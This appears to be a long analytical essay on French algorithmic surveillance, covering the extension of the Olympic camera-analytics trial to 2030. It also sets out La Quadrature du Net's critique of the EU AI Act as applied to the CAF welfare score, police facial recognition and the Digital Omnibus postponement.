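The software worked best with simple rules, such as that nobody should cross a certain line. It did badly at detecting falls and fires, where a fast alert could save someone. Its uneven results for weapons and abandoned objects are also a problem for the government, because preventing terrorism was one of the law's two purposes. The strongest result in the software's favour is its detection of overcrowding, which can lead to fatal crushes.

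Alerts led to very few interventions on the ground. The senators count one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mostly for intrusions. They object to measuring success this way, because an operator may only need to check an image to rule out a problem. They also note that officers were everywhere during the Games, so the software had less to add. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the Olympics, the official reason for the experiment, were a poor test of whether the technology is useful.

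Other choices limited what anyone could learn. The interior ministry decided from the start not to use drones or self-learning algorithms. It selected three suppliers, but only two had their software used: Wintics in Paris and on the railways, and Videtics in Cannes. Users could not choose their supplier, and a ministry official had to supervise the setup throughout.

The committee concluded that the experiment had not harmed public freedoms in its design or its use. The CNIL carried out six inspections during the Games and three afterwards. It told the senators that the uses it saw had kept to the events allowed by law, although it had not yet closed its files. The evidence doesn't show that operators secretly went beyond the listed uses, but Levain objects largely to uses that the law permits.

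The senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it. All four users wanted to keep it or at least continue the trial. The senators therefore recommended extending the trial, allowing it in more kinds of places, giving users more freedom to choose and configure the software, and improving training, public information and evaluation.

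### The end date moves to 2030

Parliament first voted to extend the experiment through a clause in the transport security bill, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the clause on 24 April 2025. An amendment must have at least an indirect link with the bill it amends, and the judges found none here, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Conseil. The judges did not rule on whether extending the experiment would infringe anyone's rights. The transport law appeared in the Journal officiel (2025) a few days later. The original authorisation had already expired on 31 March.

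The government tried again to extend the trial in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. When the law committee examined the bill on 10 December 2025, its rapporteur conceded that the evaluations had produced no definitive conclusions, partly for lack of time, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Opposition members tried to delete the extension but failed. Article 47 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), the final text of 5 February, moved the trial's end date to 31 December 2027.

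That text also includes some measures the senators had advised. It requires training on civil liberties and ethics, and it lets municipal surveillance staff who are not police officers see alerts under a police officer's supervision. It also orders a new evaluation by 30 September 2027.

A public-order bill known as RIPOST contained a further extension of automated camera surveillance, which members of the Assemblée removed and the government then restored. In Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026), adopted in July, the government set the end date at 31 December 2030 and postponed the evaluation from 2027 to 2030. It justified the wider scope by citing the senators' recommendation to test the technology in more varied settings. The Senate adopted the final version, Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), on 21 July, and the Conseil constitutionnel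 upheld nearly all of the law that summer.

Article 50 of that law sets the present rules. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), cameras may now use the software around buildings and public places where the risk of terrorism or serious violence is particularly high, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The government gave a tourist site and an international summit as examples of the wider scope. The interior minister decides which places qualify, and the list had not appeared when the group wrote in September. Authorisations for these places can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, so the group expects near-permanent surveillance in some of them.

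Levain's prediction has held up well so far. The trial was meant to last less than two years but is now due to end more than seven years after it began, and it no longer requires an event such as a concert or a match. Inconclusive results became a reason to continue, and parliament granted the second extension before receiving the evaluation it had ordered with the first. The experiment stopped for more than ten months, from April 2025 until the Winter Games law, but only because the first extension was in the wrong bill.

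The law is still formally temporary, and parliament could let it lapse in 2030. The fear that event detection would lead to facial recognition has not come true in law, since neither the Winter Games law nor the government's July amendment changes the ban. Lawmakers also dropped a proposal by the deputy Paul Midy to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets. The group says shops are widely installing it anyway, although the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal.

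## Why the group says the EU AI Act legitimises surveillance

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers public bodies as well as companies, so it could in principle have restrained both the CAF score and the automated cameras, but La Quadrature du Net expects it to restrain neither. The group explains why most fully in *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue*, published in May 2024, the day after member states gave the law their final approval. The text is unsigned, and Levain may have worked on it. It is unclear whether she has ever spoken publicly about the Act, so this section attributes the argument to the group.

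### How the Act sorts systems

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems, the next tier down, are legal but carry duties. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* distinguishes two kinds. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety rules already cover, such as toys, cars and surgical robots. The others are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include policing, employment and public benefits. Chatbots and AI-generated images mostly carry only a transparency duty, and the Act leaves most other software unregulated.

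Developers of high-risk systems must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check data quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use these systems must assess their effect on fundamental rights. They must also register them in a public EU database, except in policing and migration.

The AI Act is modelled on product safety law, as the legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. A manufacturer checks its product against technical standards, declares that it conforms, and can then sell it across the EU. No outside body has to confirm the declaration for a welfare system, so CNAF, which builds its own score, would be certifying itself.

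### A welfare score, article by article

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. CNAF's score seems to fit, since it is a prediction and CNAF estimated the weights from data. It doesn't matter that the weights then stay fixed for years, because adaptation after deployment is optional under the definition. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, probably don't exempt the score either. They exclude some uses of logistic regression, the type of model CNAF uses, but the passage is about speeding up established optimisation methods, not scoring risk.

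The ban on social scoring is harder to apply. La Quadrature du Net reads it as covering only centralised systems that combine data from different parts of life, such as police, work and school records. On that reading, a score confined to the welfare system stays legal.

Article 5 prohibits scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour. The group describes only the first case. The second can happen inside a single agency, and a lone mother who faces a home visit because she has a low wage and draws in-work benefit could try to rely on it. CNAF would answer that a check is not a penalty and that the score follows the measured risk of overpayment. It isn't obvious who would win, but the group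 conceded the point too early. It also uses the term "social scoring" loosely. La Quadrature du Net's *French family welfare scoring algorithm challenged in court by 15 organisations* (2024) calls the CAF score a "social scoring algorithm", five months after the group had concluded that the ban didn't cover it.

If the ban doesn't apply, the high-risk rules probably do. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score used to find money to reclaim comes close to that wording, though CNAF could say that the score only selects files for inspectors to review. The entry on public benefits has no exemption for fraud detection, unlike the neighbouring entry on credit scoring.

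The group worries about a filter in Article 6. A system in one of the sensitive areas is exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or poses no significant risk for another reason, and the provider makes that assessment itself. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, obtained an internal paper in which the European Parliament's own legal service objected to the "high level of subjectivity" this leaves to companies. CNAF's argument in court that the score is not a decision sounds a lot like a claim that it is preparatory work. However, Article 6 also keeps any Annex III system that profiles people in the high-risk category, whatever its task. CNAF's score is profiling because it uses someone's income and family circumstances to estimate how likely their file is to contain an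 overpayment, so the filter shouldn't help CNAF.

La Quadrature du Net considers the resulting duties procedural and useless against discrimination. That is a little harsh, since Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. But the Act doesn't define how much over-representation is too much, and CNAF already looked for bias in its October 2025 study and did not conclude that it should stop scoring.

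### Police cameras, article by article

Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, for example software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Maggiore and her co-authors, journalists at Investigate Europe, count 16 such crimes, including a loosely worded "environmental crime".

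In its analysis, the group says little about the conditions on the exceptions for live facial recognition. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. The exceptions apply in a member state only if it has passed a law to use them. France has no such law, and its camera experiment excludes facial recognition, so live facial recognition by French police remains illegal.

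The Act does not ban identifying people from recorded images, but classes it as high-risk. Police may do it only in connection with an offence, a threat or a missing person, and in most cases need authorisation within 48 hours. French police already compare images with photographs in the TAJ, the national file of people who have come up in criminal investigations. La Quadrature du Net argues that this breaches European law because the practice rests on a short mention in a 2012 decree, with no rules on who may use it or when. If the group is right that there are no such rules, the Act's conditions would be stricter than any French police now follow.

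The Act mostly does not cover event detection, the kind of software France tested at the Olympics. It defines remote biometric identification as comparing people's biometric data with a reference database, and software that looks for a fall or an abandoned suitcase doesn't use a database of people. The ban would therefore not apply even if the group is right that such software processes biometric data. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, doesn't include event detection either, unless the software also sorts people by sensitive traits, reads emotions or profiles suspects. The group wrote that camera analysis would be high-risk "at most", which seems right. The French law of 2023, which limits the software to a list of events and requires a prefect's order, is much stricter on this point than the Act. Levain told the BBC that leaving out facial recognition didn't make the decisive difference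 with the Olympic cameras, and her point would apply equally to a European law that draws its line at identification.

Another gap is the law enforcement exception to the Act's ban on software that infers a person's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data. La Quadrature du Net takes this exception to mean that police may make such inferences. The wording is less clear, since it refers to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images and to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A court could read the last phrase narrowly, but would not have to.

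Article 2 contains the widest exemption, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whoever operates them. According to Maggiore and colleagues, police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on a climate protest. The word "exclusively" should keep ordinary policing within the Act, but French authorities would have a precedent for interpreting "national security" broadly, because the Conseil d'État counted radical political groups among the threats to it in the connection-data case. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the exemption conflicts with EU Court rulings of 2020 and 2022, which hold private companies to EU law even when they work for national security. The 2020 ruling is presumably the one that Messaud and Levain accused the Conseil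 d'État of misreading.

### A market, and a permission

La Quadrature du Net draws two general criticisms from these provisions. The first is that regulating by risk was always meant to build a market. The group points to industry's great influence in the private standards bodies that write the technical rules, the protection of trade secrets throughout the text, and a chapter of measures to support innovation. It argues that the Act's real function is to make AI socially acceptable so that it can spread.

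Kaminski and Selbst's description of the Act as product safety law gives this some support, but safety law serves protection as well as trade, because it also keeps dangerous goods off the market. The better objection is that product safety law is poorly suited to surveillance. A toy is dangerous when it has a defect, but the group objects to a camera system that follows people through a station even if it works exactly as its maker promised.

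The second criticism is that a ban with exceptions works as a permission. The group calls the exceptions a foot in the door. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) also warns that they may help to legitimise live facial recognition. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is very critical of state algorithms, told Investigate Europe that this argument is legally wrong. He said an exception to a ban doesn't make something legal, because constitutions and national laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, replied in the same article that this protection usually comes after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

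Ekker is right about the law, but the group has a point politically. A government that wants live facial recognition can now copy the Act's conditions into a bill and present it as European good practice. La Quadrature du Net's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* reports that Bruno Retailleau, then interior minister, called for "highly regulated" real-time use in criminal investigations, which is roughly what the Act lets governments authorise.

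### France's part in the negotiations

La Quadrature du Net says the French government bears a "historic responsibility" for the result. It accuses the government of protecting police powers and of weakening the rules to benefit the AI company Mistral, in the name of digital sovereignty. The group thinks the sovereignty argument was a sham, because Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft as soon as negotiators reached a deal.

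Journalists at Investigate Europe checked much of this against more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". A year later France warned that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role". It also wrote that in cases of violent extremism or terrorist risk, police should still be able to search for a person by signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge. The French government did not respond to the journalists before publication.

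So the charge holds up on national security and on searches by belief, but it is a less complete explanation of the text as a whole. Eight governments, including Italy's and Hungary's, later backed France on national security. Spain defended predictive policing, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. The Parliament also gave way. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* notes that the December 2023 deal departed from the Parliament's earlier support for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance.

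### What defenders of the Act reply

In a paper for the Institut Jacques Delors, Barichella (2025) concedes that the Act is imperfect but calls it a real attempt by democratic institutions to regain control of a sector that some fear will soon escape them. Lequesne (2025), in *IA et ordre public*, treats it as building, imperfectly, on limits that data protection law had already set for police algorithms. The Act also fills a gap in French criminal proceedings, where France has no separate statute on AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas France* identifies it as the main binding framework there.

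Katia Roux of Amnesty International France, which is suing CNAF alongside the group, makes the most persuasive defence of the Act. She told the parliamentary inquiry of March 2026 that the EU's digital laws have gaps but are the best guarantees available, according to the Assemblée nationale transcript. The ban on live facial recognition is an example. Before the Act, only general privacy law would have restricted the French parliament if it had tried to legalise the technology for use against shoplifting. Now the Act also sets an explicit limit. The ban has wide exceptions, but a national law can't go beyond them.

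### The Digital Omnibus and the open letter

The Commission then proposed to loosen the Act before most of it applied. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, included changes to the AI Act, and the EU institutions began talks on these on 23 March 2026, according to the compliance firm Glacis (2026). Shortly before the talks, 40 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, headed "Safeguard the AI Act".

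The letter asked the institutions to reject the amendment. It complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, and that the changes would make it harder for fundamental rights bodies to demand documents from companies and public institutions. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had declared not to be high-risk. Parliament and member states wanted to keep the requirement but have providers register less information. For example, providers would not have to give their reason for claiming the exemption.

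Two years before it defended the Act's "core safeguards" in the letter, the group had written that the law would be "of no use in curbing the current drift". The group can consistently oppose cuts to a law it finds too weak, and it had taken that line before. La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit* (2025) criticises both the Act's many exceptions and leaders' wish to trim its few principles. The letter is also a joint text, and 40 organisations rarely agree on every word. But the group's 2024 verdict was too sweeping, because a register of exempted systems and a right for watchdogs to see documents are useful to a group that had to fight for years to see CNAF's code.

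Le Querrec, speaking at the same hearing as Roux, called the Omnibus particularly worrying because it weakens the model that the GDPR stood for.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the bans, which were already in force. Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in service when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes a system's design.

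| Use | Treatment under the Act | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring that meets either test in Article 5 | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Other welfare risk scores | Probably high-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 if already in service |
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with exceptions that need a national law | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Facial recognition on recorded images | High-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 if already in service |
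| Event detection without identification | Mostly outside the listed categories | No date |

The postponement has a limited effect on the CAF score. CNAF put its new model into service in January 2026, so it could have waited until 2030 to comply under the old timetable too. The postponement does give it more freedom to make changes. CNAF plans to drop one of its two models in March 2027. Under the old dates, someone could have argued that this was a significant change that triggered the duties at once, but the switch now comes too early to trigger them. Either way, the case before the Conseil d'État has to rely on data protection and discrimination law, and the social scoring ban is the only part of the Act that might help.

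In video surveillance, live facial recognition stays banned and event detection stays mostly unregulated at EU level, but the delay affects tools for searching recorded images. A police force that introduces a new search tool before December 2027 can now use it until 2030 without meeting the Act's conditions. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the start.

### After the Paris summit

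The group's dispute with the Act is part of a broader rejection of AI. France hosted an international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, at which President Macron said that Europe had to accelerate. La Quadrature du Net saw a rush to adopt AI in hospitals, schools and the unemployment agency, along with €109 billion of promised private investment and faster permits for data centres. It argued that data centres already compete with other needs. In Marseille, it said, their growth had delayed the electrification of docks, so cruise ships went on polluting a nearby district. It also warned that Europe's rivalry with China and the United States could lead to "techno-fascism". People can check the Marseille claim, but the warning about techno-fascism is a political judgement, and the article does little to show how subsidies for data centres would lead to it.

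Hiatus, the group's coalition against the spread of AI, was launching at about the same time. Its participants include Framasoft, which *IA et capitalisme* (2025) describes as a French association that provides free online tools as an alternative to those of the large platforms. For a coalition opposed to the spread of AI, sorting AI into acceptable and unacceptable uses already concedes too much.

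The group takes the same position on facial recognition, rejecting any improvement of the legal framework and demanding a complete ban. In autumn 2026 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify people in the protest movement then under way. La Quadrature du Net responded with *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), which traces the technique back to Alphonse Bertillon's body measurements for the Paris police in the 1880s and to the identity papers that France imposed on colonised people and Travellers.
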